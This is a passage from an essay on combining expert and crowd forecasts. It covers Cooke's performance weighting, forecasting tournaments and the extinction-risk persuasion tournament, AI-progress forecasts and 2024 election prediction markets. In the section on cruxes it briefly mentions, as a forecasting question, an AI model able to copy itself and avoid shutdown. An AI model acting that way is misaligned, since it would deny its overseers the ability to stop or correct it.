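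The information score is the sum of *p* × ln(*p*/*r*) over the intervals, where *r* is the share of the range that each interval takes up. Carol's outer intervals each take up 20% of the range and her inner ones 30%, so her score is 0.1 × ln(0.05/0.2) + 0.9 × ln(0.45/0.3) = 0.23. Dan's score is more than three times as high, but his calibration score is about fifty times lower. Their best guesses are identical, but Carol gets nearly all the weight because she has a better idea of how far off those guesses might be.

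However, averaging the two equally would work slightly better here. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the equal average are about 21 and 79, so it misses one true value, as Carol does, but its intervals are slightly narrower than hers. The weights can therefore identify the better expert without improving the combined answer, and only data can show whether they usually improve it.

### Clemen's objection

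Cooke and Goossens's database covers 45 panels with 521 experts. Performance weights did better than equal weights on the seed questions, but those weights had been calculated from the same questions. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) instead left out one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others and scored the result on the omitted question. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 panels, which could easily be chance.

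Cooke (2008) replied in *Response to discussants* that this test is biased against performance weights, and he later gave an example. Two experts predict the tosses of a coin. One always gives heads an 80% chance and the other always gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails they have done equally well, so they get equal weights and the combined forecast for heads is 50%. If a tester leaves out one of the tails, the first expert looks better and gets four times the weight of the second. The combined forecast then gives the omitted tail only a 32% chance, and an omitted head would get the same 32%.

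Cooke instead took 13 panels with at least 16 seed questions each, split each panel's questions in half, and used each half to set weights for the other. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. Later researchers disagreed. Colson and Cooke (2017) recount in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that Lin and Cheng left out one question at a time and found a significant advantage for performance weights in a set of 28 panels, but no significant advantage in a larger set of 40. Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible split in 62 panels, and performance weights won in 45.

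Colson and Cooke then studied 33 newer panels, setting the weights on 80% of the seed questions and testing them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 panels. Their combined score (calibration times information) was typically 3.4 times that of equal weights on the questions used to set them, but only 1.4 times on the held-out questions. Clemen was therefore right that the original comparison overstated the advantage of performance weights.

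*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the set to 49 panels, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. Performance weights did better in 42 of the panels.

### Where the advantage comes from

Most of the experts were badly calibrated. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke 2018) reports that 87 of the 320 experts in the 33 panels had a calibration score above 0.05. In the 49 panels, 140 of the 530 experts did. These counts are rough, because ten questions are too few to measure an expert's calibration precisely. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke 2013) calculates that an expert whose 90% intervals contain the truth only 60% of the time would still pass this test almost half the time.

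The equal-weight average was much better calibrated than its members. By Colson and Cooke's figures, its calibration score fell below 0.05 in only one of the 33 panels. Averaging overconfident distributions centered on different values produces a wide one, which usually contains the truth. The independent average is therefore a strong baseline here too, though it can be too vague to be useful.

Performance weights mainly reduce this vagueness. On held-out questions in the 49 panels, performance-weighted distributions had an average calibration score of 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equally weighted ones. The performance-weighted distributions did better overall because they were more concentrated.

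That makes the 42 wins less impressive than they look. A panel with ten seed questions leaves two for the test, and overconfidence is hard to detect with only two questions. By the model's formula, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an average calibration score of about 0.56 on two questions. If she halved the width of all her intervals without learning anything, they would contain the truth about 59% of the time (assuming normally distributed errors), and her average would fall to about 0.32. But her information score would roughly double, so the product of the two scores would rise. The actual fall in calibration was smaller than this, which suggests that the weights do reflect some real knowledge, but this isn't conclusive because the equal-weight intervals may have been too wide.

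Another test of real knowledge is whose best guesses are closer to the truth, since narrow intervals don't help with that. In Eggstaff and colleagues' analysis, the performance-weighted median was closer than the equal-weight median in 74% of 75 million held-out predictions. Those predictions reuse the same questions many times, so they amount to far fewer independent tests. An earlier study at Delft found no significant difference.

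Cooke and colleagues also compared best guesses, though on the same questions they had used to set the weights. Averaging the experts' medians typically gave errors 1.65 times as large as the performance-weighted distribution did, and 1.46 times as large as the equal-weight distribution did. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts how unsure they were and combining their whole distributions. Weighting by performance instead of equally reduced the typical error by only about a tenth.

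One of their seed questions asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the medians of both combined distributions were close to 200.

Differences between experts are not just luck. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel a thousand times, giving each imaginary expert a mixture of real experts' answers. If only luck separated the real experts, the real panels should look like the shuffled ones. But in 20 of the 49 panels, the experts' average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. Chance would produce two or three such panels. They conclude that equal weights can't be as good as performance weights. This goes too far, because equal weights did slightly better even though Carol was consistently better calibrated than Dan.

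### Letting accuracy decide

In 15 of Colson and Cooke's 33 panels, the standard version of the classical model gave all the weight to a single expert. This is far from agreement, because that expert can outweigh everyone else without persuading anyone. In the groups Laughlin studied, a member who was right had to show the others why or find an ally. This weighting helps only if somebody on the panel is well calibrated, and in about a fifth of the panels nobody passed the test.

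It also matters how the organisers measure accuracy. Cooke imagines two forecasters who each predict rain on 1,000 days, using the probabilities 5%, 15% and so on up to 95% equally often. The first is perfectly calibrated. When the second says less than 50%, it never rains, and when she says more, it always does. Her Brier score is 0.083, about half the first forecaster's 0.168, and lower is better. Cooke takes this as a reason not to add up scores of this kind, because the second forecaster's probabilities are badly wrong. Her forecasts would still be more useful to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, since they perfectly separate the rainy days from the dry ones.

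### Reputation among peers

Asking experts whom to trust would be quicker than testing them. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tried this in six workshops with 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity. Participants first rated how well they expected themselves and each of the others to do on five to ten factual questions, then answered the questions.

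Participants agreed closely about who the experts were. Their ratings of themselves correlated with their peers' ratings of them at 0.68 to 0.94, even in workshops where most participants had just met and had heard only a minute or so about each other's careers.

The ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. The correlation between ratings and accuracy was not statistically significant in any workshop, before or after discussion. But each workshop had only 13 to 25 people, so a modest relationship could easily have gone undetected. More respected experts did tend to be slightly more accurate: the average correlation across all six workshops, weighted by size, was about 0.18, which would account for about 3% of the variation in accuracy.

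In Pursuit's *When experts get it spectacularly wrong*, Burgman says that five groups working separately on a forecasting experiment for US intelligence all found that experience, publications and status were no guide to accuracy. Weights based on scientific citations can also produce badly calibrated combinations of expert judgments, according to Colson and Cooke's 2018 review. If participants in an idealized discussion defer to the people they respect most, they may readily agree on whom to follow but gain little accuracy.

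### Discussion between two private estimates

Burgman's workshops also used a procedure that his group later developed into the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each participant privately gave a lowest value, a highest value, a best guess and a level of confidence. A facilitator displayed all the answers, and the group discussed what the questions meant and what evidence people had. Everyone then privately answered again, and the organisers averaged the second answers. As in a Delphi panel, nobody had to agree, but here the participants could question one another directly.

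Average accuracy improved after discussion in all six workshops. Among 13 frog biologists, several of the most experienced improved substantially once the group had clarified the questions, so unclear questions may have kept them from using their expertise in the first round. In five of the workshops, the average after discussion was about as accurate as the most respected participant's first answers, or more accurate.

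Those comparisons do not settle whether discussion beats the independent average. Burgman and colleagues report that individuals became more accurate, but this would happen somewhat even if people only moved towards one another. Also, no control group answered twice without seeing feedback. *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, by Hanea, McBride and colleagues, describes continuing disagreement about how best to collect and combine judgments, mostly over the merits of performance weights.

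### Do seed questions resemble the real ones?

Performance weights are useful only if experts who do well on the seed questions also do well on the questions of interest. Almanac questions don't meet this condition. Colson and Cooke's review reports that experts do no better on them than other people, and that a person's score on them doesn't predict performance in her own field. This is another reason to be cautious about applying the results from Dalkey's students to experts. Good seed questions come from unpublished data or forthcoming reports in the experts' own field.

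Even then, there can be a gap between the seed questions and the questions of interest. In one study, nine experts estimated the damage that invasive species carried by ships had done to the Great Lakes. The 13 seed questions covered quantities such as the commercial fish catch in 2006, which government agencies had not yet published. The questions of interest included what the catch would have been if the St Lawrence Seaway had never opened. Performance weights scored 0.93 for calibration and gave seven of the nine experts no weight. Equal weights scored only 0.04, and this was the one panel of the 33 in which the equal-weight average failed. But forecasting an official statistic takes different skills from estimating what would have happened without the invasive species, and nobody will ever be able to check those estimates against an observed answer.

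Reliability can also vary by subject. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) uses seed questions to weight the answers of several language models. A single weight for each model worked well when its reliability was similar across subjects. Cooke's method helped mainly by letting the weights vary by subject, which requires seed questions in each subject.

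Seed questions that are similar to the real ones also tend to be similar to each other. If all of them concern the same unusual year, a single surprise can make every expert look badly calibrated. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) found that with related questions the usual score could reject up to 68% of perfectly calibrated simulated experts, instead of the intended 5%. In three real studies in the social sciences, 18 to 21 seed questions were equivalent to only 11 to 13 independent ones. Adding more questions eventually stops helping, as it does with judges whose errors are correlated. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, then however many there are, they are equivalent to at most about 15 independent ones.

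Some subjects have no seed questions. Cooke and Goossens say the method suits quantities that nobody can measure in practice but that resemble things people have measured, such as a substance's toxicity to humans when there are data on animals. It does not suit questions about the inclinations of a god, on which nobody is an expert in this sense. They advise organisers who can't find relevant seed questions to give up on rational consensus and either survey the range of expert opinion or give each interested party an equal say.

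## Forecasters who deliberate and are scored later

A forecasting tournament scores people on the questions an organisation cares about, rather than on seed questions that stand in for them. The best-known tournament ran from 2011 to 2015 and was funded by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Five university groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events, such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 2012. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, a team that included the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock.

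### Alone, in teams and among the best

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the experiments that the project ran in its first two years, on 199 questions. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned volunteers to four groups. The first group worked alone. The second also worked alone but could see how everyone else's forecasts were distributed. The third joined online teams of up to 25, whose members exchanged news articles, reasons and criticism, and the fourth traded in a prediction market. Some people in each group first took a 45-minute course, which taught them, for example, to start from how often similar events had happened before. In the second year, the researchers put the 60 best forecasters from the first year, whom they called superforecasters, into five elite teams.

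These are individual forecasters' average Brier scores in the second year, grouped by when they made the forecast while a question was open. They are half the published figures because Mellers and colleagues used Brier's original scale.

| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.23 | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Alone, trained | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Team, untrained | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
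| Team, trained | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Team members might have improved just by moving their forecasts towards one another's. The first-year volunteers who saw other people's forecasts but did not discuss them provide a partial check. They were more accurate than those who saw no one else's forecasts, but less accurate than team members, even though teams were not systematically shown one another's forecasts. So discussion seems to have helped in a way that seeing forecasts alone did not.

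Dalkey's students gained nothing from exchanging reasons, but they could not look anything up. The volunteers could, and their questions stayed open for 102 days on average, so one member could bring in an article that the others had missed. Members who commented more were also more accurate, but the correlation was weak (about 0.2), and keen people may both comment more and forecast better. The teams were also given extra training in how to work together, so their accuracy may not be due to discussion alone.

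These results don't show that a team's combined forecast beat the independent average, because the scores are for individuals. Suppose that the untrained people working alone, who scored 0.195 in the middle weeks, typically differed from their average forecast by about 22 percentage points. The variance of their forecasts would be about 0.05, so their average forecast would have scored about 0.145, better than the typical untrained team member's 0.16. The team's average would also have beaten 0.16, by an amount that depends on how much its members still disagreed.

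Selecting the best forecasters made the largest difference. The top forecasters in the first year did not slip back towards the average in the second, as they should have if luck had put them on top. Mellers et al. (2015), in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, report the same result for two years in a row. Superforecasters also worked harder, making 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. Frequent updating can't fully explain their accuracy, because their forecasts in a question's first week were about as accurate as those of untrained people working alone in its last week. But all 60 worked in elite teams, so the experiment can't separate their talent from the benefit of having talented teammates.

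Selection matters for AI forecasters too. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) compares AI bots with ten professional forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus. A team of the ten best bots was practically level with the professionals, trailing by 0.26 points per question, while a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12. Including everyone is therefore a poor policy when many participants are weak and the organisers have scores that identify them.

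### Why averages are too cautious

The Good Judgment Project combined its forecasts by giving some forecasters more weight than others, discounting old forecasts, and then extremizing the result, which means moving the combined probability closer to 0 or 1. Extremizing can make sense even when individual forecasters are overconfident, because their average can still be too cautious. The project's forecasters were overconfident: when they said "100%" early in a question's forecasting period, they were right only about 70% of the time.

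Suppose three forecasters start from even odds, and each finds an independent piece of evidence that favours the event by 7 to 3. Each correctly says 70%, so their average is 70%. Someone who had all three pieces would multiply the odds, get about 12.7 to 1, and say 93%. If all three forecasters had instead found the same piece, the right answer would still be 70%.

One common formula replaces the average *p* with

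*p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ)

Setting *a* = 1 leaves the average unchanged, while *a* = 3 moves an average of 70% to 93%. The right value of *a* depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps, which can't be determined from three forecasts of 70% alone. If their evidence is separate, staying at 70% gives an expected Brier score of 0.12, compared with 0.07 for 93%. If they all read the same article, extremizing to 93% raises the expected score from 0.21 to 0.26, which is worse than forecasting 50%. Tournament organisers can test values of *a* on questions that have already resolved, but nobody can do this for a kind of question that never resolves.

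The formula also assumes that everyone started from 50%. If three people start from a base rate of 20% and separate evidence brings each of them up to 40%, pooling the evidence gives 83%, but the formula would lower the answer to 23%.

Jonathan Baron and other members of the project give a second reason to extremize, which is that careless errors pull the mean towards the middle, whatever evidence forecasters have. Someone who ought to say 98%, for example, can err upwards by only two points but downwards by far more. Using the median mostly avoids this, but it doesn't correct for forecasters having separate evidence.

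The three forecasters in the example already agree, so a panel that aimed only at agreement would stop at 70%, although its members' combined evidence supports 93%. Perfectly rational people would move to 93%, because each would infer from the others' forecasts that the others had seen new evidence. Real people may instead take the others' 70% as confirmation that 70% is right.

### Four months of argument about extinction

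The project's forecasters soon learned how they had done, but people who forecast events at the end of the century may never find out. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warn in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments are poorly suited to such questions because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were roughly half superforecasters and half specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes, participants first made forecasts privately. They then debated online in separate groups of superforecasters and specialists. Finally, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists, and the merged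 groups debated again and submitted new forecasts.

The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the participants argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but that neither side materially changed the other's views.

Ideal reasoners who started from the same assumptions would have changed their forecasts. Karger and colleagues suggest instead that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when they would never face an embarrassing score. They point out that the people most worried about AI made particularly extreme long-run forecasts but not short-run ones. Those people also overestimated other participants' long-run forecasts of AI risk. This evidence fits the explanation, but it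 doesn't show who was wrong, because someone who honestly thinks that AI will become dangerous in 2060 should also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100.

### Looking for the questions behind the disagreement

Perhaps the two sides had not engaged closely enough. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project in April and May 2023 that brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse with no recovery. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent a median of 80 hours on it over eight weeks. The 11 concerned participants, all specialists, spent a median of 31 hours.

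The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of that small movement came from the news. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts credited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the problem. The participants therefore looked for cruxes, meaning questions (usually resolving by 2030) whose answers would change their minds most. The institute illustrates a strong crux with someone who puts the risk at 25%. She sees a 20% chance of a reassuring event, after which she would lower her forecast to 6.2%. If it doesn't happen, she would raise it to 29.7%. Her expected forecast is still 25%, as consistency requires.

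One of the best cruxes was whether an organisation that tests AI models would find one with dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer would narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by an expected 1.2 points. Such a small effect makes some sense, because people who expected a single question to settle most of their disagreement would already disagree less.

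Despite their different headline numbers, the groups made similar forecasts on some longer-term questions. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant areas by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

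The two groups started from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants thought first of what happened to large mammals when humans arrived on most continents, and they trusted arguments with many theoretical steps more than the sceptics did. These were differences in priors, not in which facts each side knew, so exchanging evidence could not remove them. Aumann's theorem excludes such differences by assuming that everyone has the same prior.

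The organisers chose these 22 people for their disagreement, so they are not a typical group, and the institute itself asks whether another disputed topic would give the same result. But their effort was closer to an idealized discussion than almost anything else researchers have observed, and these careful people still ended with estimates more than a hundredfold apart. Both groups also said they would find it highly informative to learn whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030. If the groups do come to agree, trust in colleagues may therefore be part of the reason.

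### The first answers

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate on these, and both were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than the individual forecasts by about one standard deviation.

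But individuals did not beat two crude rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast may have slightly beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The questions favoured these rules, since many concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Even so, these results don't show that the panel's discussion added much.

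The equal overall scores hide errors in opposite directions. On AI, both groups expected too little:

| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
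| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and specialists were both too optimistic about climate technology, and the specialists were further off. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median specialist predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram, and specialists predicted $3.50. It actually cost $7.50.

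On all these questions, the superforecasters expected less change than the specialists did. This made their forecasts more accurate than the specialists' on carbon capture and less accurate on AI. Their errors on AI seem to come from a habit of expecting less change, which works on most questions, rather than from carelessness.

The table suggests that the specialists understood AI better, but the strength of this evidence depends on how independent the four outcomes were. If they were fully independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would make the whole set a 1 in 32,000 event and the specialists' would make it 1 in 500, so the evidence would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1. But all four depend on how fast AI improved in general. If they amount to a single surprise, to which superforecasters gave about 10% and specialists about 25%, the evidence favours the specialists by only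 2.5 to 1. The true ratio is somewhere between these figures, and four questions aren't enough to show where.

The same caution applies to all 38 questions. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2, then by the earlier formula for shared errors they provide about as much evidence as 4.5 independent questions.

Even a sound forecast can score badly on one question. In 2011, the Good Judgment Project asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of the year. Its best forecasters started at about 20%, the historical rate, and sensibly lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which made the answer yes. By Mellers and colleagues' figures, trained teams scored 0.72, worse than the 0.66 scored by untrained people working alone.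 With 199 questions, such bad luck mostly averages out, but with the equivalent of four or five it may not.

The institute had also hoped to learn whose long-run forecasts to trust. It found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on any long-term risk. Because the questions distinguished so poorly between more and less accurate participants, this result does not help resolve the dispute about AI.

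### Wrong in the same direction

Careful people argued about extinction and failed to agree. When forecasting AI progress, different kinds of people roughly agreed on an answer that was too low, which may be a bigger problem for the idea that idealized agreement tracks the truth.

This began before the tournament, in forecasts that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected and scored from 2021 to 2023 of how well AI models would do on benchmarks such as MATH. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that both AI experts and superforecasters predicted too little progress, and that superforecasters missed by the most. By the second year, machine learning researchers had corrected much of their error. Superforecasters still underestimated progress after a round of feedback, the feature that seemed to make short-run tournaments work.

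In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compares more recent forecasts with 18 months of progress. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, and that AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they predicted within six months usually took between six and 18 months.

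Some forecasts were far off. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most, but AI reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

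Weighting the forecasters differently cannot correct an error they all share. Discussion could have helped only by raising a consideration that nearly everyone had missed or undervalued. The faster improvement in AI that began in 2024 may have been one such consideration. Todd admits he gave it too little weight, and his forecasts often fell halfway between the new trend and the old one.

Todd's method makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates. A forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low in July, but nobody can be sure it was too high until the year is over. Todd scored the forecasts in October and chose which ones to discuss. The timing and selection can't explain a score of 94% where most people expected less than 32%, but they could exaggerate how one-sided the errors were.

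Some forecasts were accurate or too fast. Most forecasters, including Todd, rightly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised to about 75%. Yet even this scenario underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

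*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's newest project, which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. The panel can't yet confirm Todd's ranking independently, because Todd took several of the forecasts from it. The 2022 tournament is a better check, and it gives the same order for superforecasters and experts on AI.

The panel's opinions have also been hard to interpret correctly. The institute had to revise its first results after readers found an error in how it had presented a question that asked panellists to predict other people's judgments. In February 2026, it published superforecasters' views on when AI would beat them on the institute's forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in superforecasters, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that "bullish" was the wrong word for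 those views. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that by July the institute had announced that AI agents were probably level with skilled human forecasters on that benchmark.

Todd's ranking is also a ranking by optimism. In a period when AI moved fast, the groups that expected the most from it did best, but they might have given the same answers if it had moved slowly. The specialists in climate technology were also more optimistic than the superforecasters, and they did worse. Showing that a group tracks the truth about AI would require its forecasts from both fast and slow periods, or on several kinds of progress, some of which advanced quickly while others stalled. Benchmark scores and company revenues have mostly risen together, so even a long list of them can't provide that test.

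The tournament's next large set of answers arrives in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. Taken alone, a yes would favour the specialists by 9 to 1, but it would count for less because it would result from the same fast trend as earlier answers.

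## Prediction markets

Traders in a prediction market pool what they know by buying and selling, rather than by talking, as forecasting teams do. They don't have to give reasons or accept anyone else's.

### How a trade moves the price

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a candidate wins and nothing if she loses. Erin has paid for a private poll and thinks the chance is 75%. Other traders are offering 100 contracts at 60 cents, 100 at 65, 100 at 70 and 100 at 80. Erin buys the first three lots for $195. If she is right about the probability, those 300 contracts are worth $225 on average, so she expects to make $30. She doesn't buy the fourth lot because she values a contract at 75 cents, not 80. Her purchases have moved the latest price from 60 cents to 70 without her telling anyone about the poll.

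The people who sold to her also expect to profit. A seller at 60 cents risks 40 cents to win 60 if the candidate loses, which looks like a good bet to someone who puts the candidate's chance at 50%. Neither side has to persuade the other, and they may still disagree when the market closes. But traders who are often wrong run out of money, so influence should shift towards the accurate ones, much as Cooke's seed questions shift weight between experts.

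A market made up only of Aumann's ideal reasoners would not work, because they would not trade. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved in 1982 that rational traders with a common prior have no reason to trade, since each would take the other's offer as a sign that the other knew something. Real markets therefore depend partly on people who trade out of overconfidence, loyalty or boredom. Their losses pay for other people's research. Even if ideal traders did trade, they would pool all their information only if the contract met Ostrovsky's separability condition.

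Charles Manski showed in 2006 that a market price can also differ from traders' average belief. Suppose all traders have the same budget and each spends all of it on the side they think is underpriced. At 60 cents, the market balances when 60% of traders think the chance is above 60% and 40% think it is below. Their average belief could be anything from 36% to 84%. If traders stake less when their expected gain is small, the price comes closer to their average belief, weighted by how much money each has.

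### The 2024 election

In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) compared market prices with the leading poll-based models over the last month of the 2024 US campaign. Their main source was trading records supplied by Kalshi, a regulated American exchange. They also used prices from Polymarket, a larger exchange that runs on a blockchain, and PredictIt, which limits each trader to $850 per contract. They calculated a Brier score for each day and averaged the daily scores.

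| | National race | Seven battleground states | 19 Senate races | 24 House districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.090 | 0.229 (16 districts) |
| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.090 | 0.241 |
| PredictIt | 0.219 | – | – | – |
| Silver Bulletin (model) | 0.241 | – | – | – |
| The Economist (model) | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.108 | – |
| FiveThirtyEight (model) | 0.252 | 0.230 | 0.094 | 0.192 |

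They also calculated how much a trader would have gained or lost by following one of the models and buying a contract on Kalshi every day, on whichever side the model gave a higher probability than the market did. The trader would have lost 92 to 100 cents per dollar staked in the national race and 50 to 83 cents in the battleground states. In the Senate races, a trader following FiveThirtyEight would have gained 5 cents per dollar, while one following The Economist would have lost 7 cents.

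In the House districts, the same strategy with FiveThirtyEight's model earned 58 cents per dollar. Kalshi opened these contracts only six days before the election, and they attracted $236,000 in total, compared with $168 million for the two main presidential contracts. With so little to win, few people had a reason to research a district. Crane and Strumpf accept that the sample is too small to show whether thin trading or chance explains the result.

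The national result is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on one outcome, scored thirty times. Kalshi's price for Trump averaged about 57 cents that month, and FiveThirtyEight's model gave him about 50%. If Harris had won, Kalshi would have scored about 0.33 and the model 0.25, and the ranking would have reversed. Trump's victory favours Kalshi's forecast over the model's by a ratio of only 57 to 50. The profitability test adds little, since a trader who lost every dollar had bought Harris contracts every day. The battleground states don't help much either, because Trump won all seven and the polls tended to be wrong in the same direction in each.

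PredictIt's price for a Trump win was 22 cents on the day before the 2016 election, which he won. The betting markets that operated in New York from 1884 to 1940 favoured the winner in nearly all of the 15 presidential elections in that period, but 15 is a small sample.

### Who sets the price

Critics in 2024 objected that the traders did not resemble the voters. Crane and Strumpf confirm this, finding that 86% of Kalshi's election traders were men and about half were under 30. But most of these people hardly affected the price, because the roughly 5% who made more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the money. Weighted by money, the party these frequent traders bet on was unrelated to how their home area had voted, though there was a modest relationship among people who made fewer trades.

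People who made a single trade put 73% of their money on Harris. The prices they paid implied a 44% chance of winning, but they won 27% of the time. The most active traders, with over 5,000 trades each, paid prices that implied a 52% chance of winning and won 51% of the time. Crane and Strumpf take this as a sign that active traders paid fair prices, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the active traders' money came from people who bought both sides. Someone who buys Trump at 57 cents and Harris at 43 cents pays a dollar and gets a dollar back, even if 57% was the wrong probability.

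If the price does come from a small, well-informed minority, then a market, unlike the crowds in the laboratory, can be accurate without most people being nearly right, as long as a few people are right and have enough money to outweigh everyone else. In 2024, one trader built a position of more than $30 million on Trump at Polymarket, where Trump's price averaged 2.4 cents more than at Kalshi. Some observers suspected manipulation, but the trader was relying partly on private polls that asked people how their neighbours would vote. Like Erin, he may have known something other traders didn't, but one election can't show whether he was skilled or lucky.

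### What a 70-cent price has meant

Measuring calibration requires many more events. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. Le estimated how far prices would have to move to match what happened, separately for each subject and length of time before the result. The correction is the extremizing formula from forecasting tournaments, with an exponent estimated from past results. An exponent above 1 means prices were too close to 50%, and one below 1 means they were too extreme.

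The estimated exponents give these probabilities for a Kalshi price of 70 cents. The probabilities do not include a second, directional correction that Le estimated.

| | Under 1 hour before | 12–24 hours | 2–7 days | Over a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 76% | 78% | 83% | 81% |
| Sports | 72% | 71% | 71% | 81% |
| Cryptocurrency prices | 70% | 70% | 72% | 76% |
| Finance | 69% | 70% | 71% | 73% |
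| Weather | 64% | 68% | 73% | 76% |
| Entertainment | 67% | 68% | 71% | 69% |

In most subjects, events priced at 70 cents happened roughly 70% of the time in the last few days before a market closed. Earlier prices were too cautious, meaning too close to 50 cents. Political prices were too cautious at nearly every point before closing, on both exchanges. They differed from the observed frequencies by about 12 percentage points on average, compared with 1 or 2 in the other subjects.

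Despite their bias, political markets had the best Brier score of the six subjects, 0.119, because their prices separated events that happened from those that didn't better than other markets' prices did. Political questions may have been easier, so the scores do not show that political traders were more skilled. A reader who knew about the bias could correct for it and get an even better forecast.

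Trade size mattered mainly in politics. On Kalshi, the exponent was 1.19 for political trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100, so a 70-cent price corresponded to a probability of about 73% in the first case and 81% in the second. This fits poorly with the idea that big traders correct everyone else's mistakes, though Le measured trade size and Crane and Strumpf mostly counted trades per person. On Polymarket, the difference was smaller and could be due to chance. Le did not test whether markets with more total trading were better calibrated.

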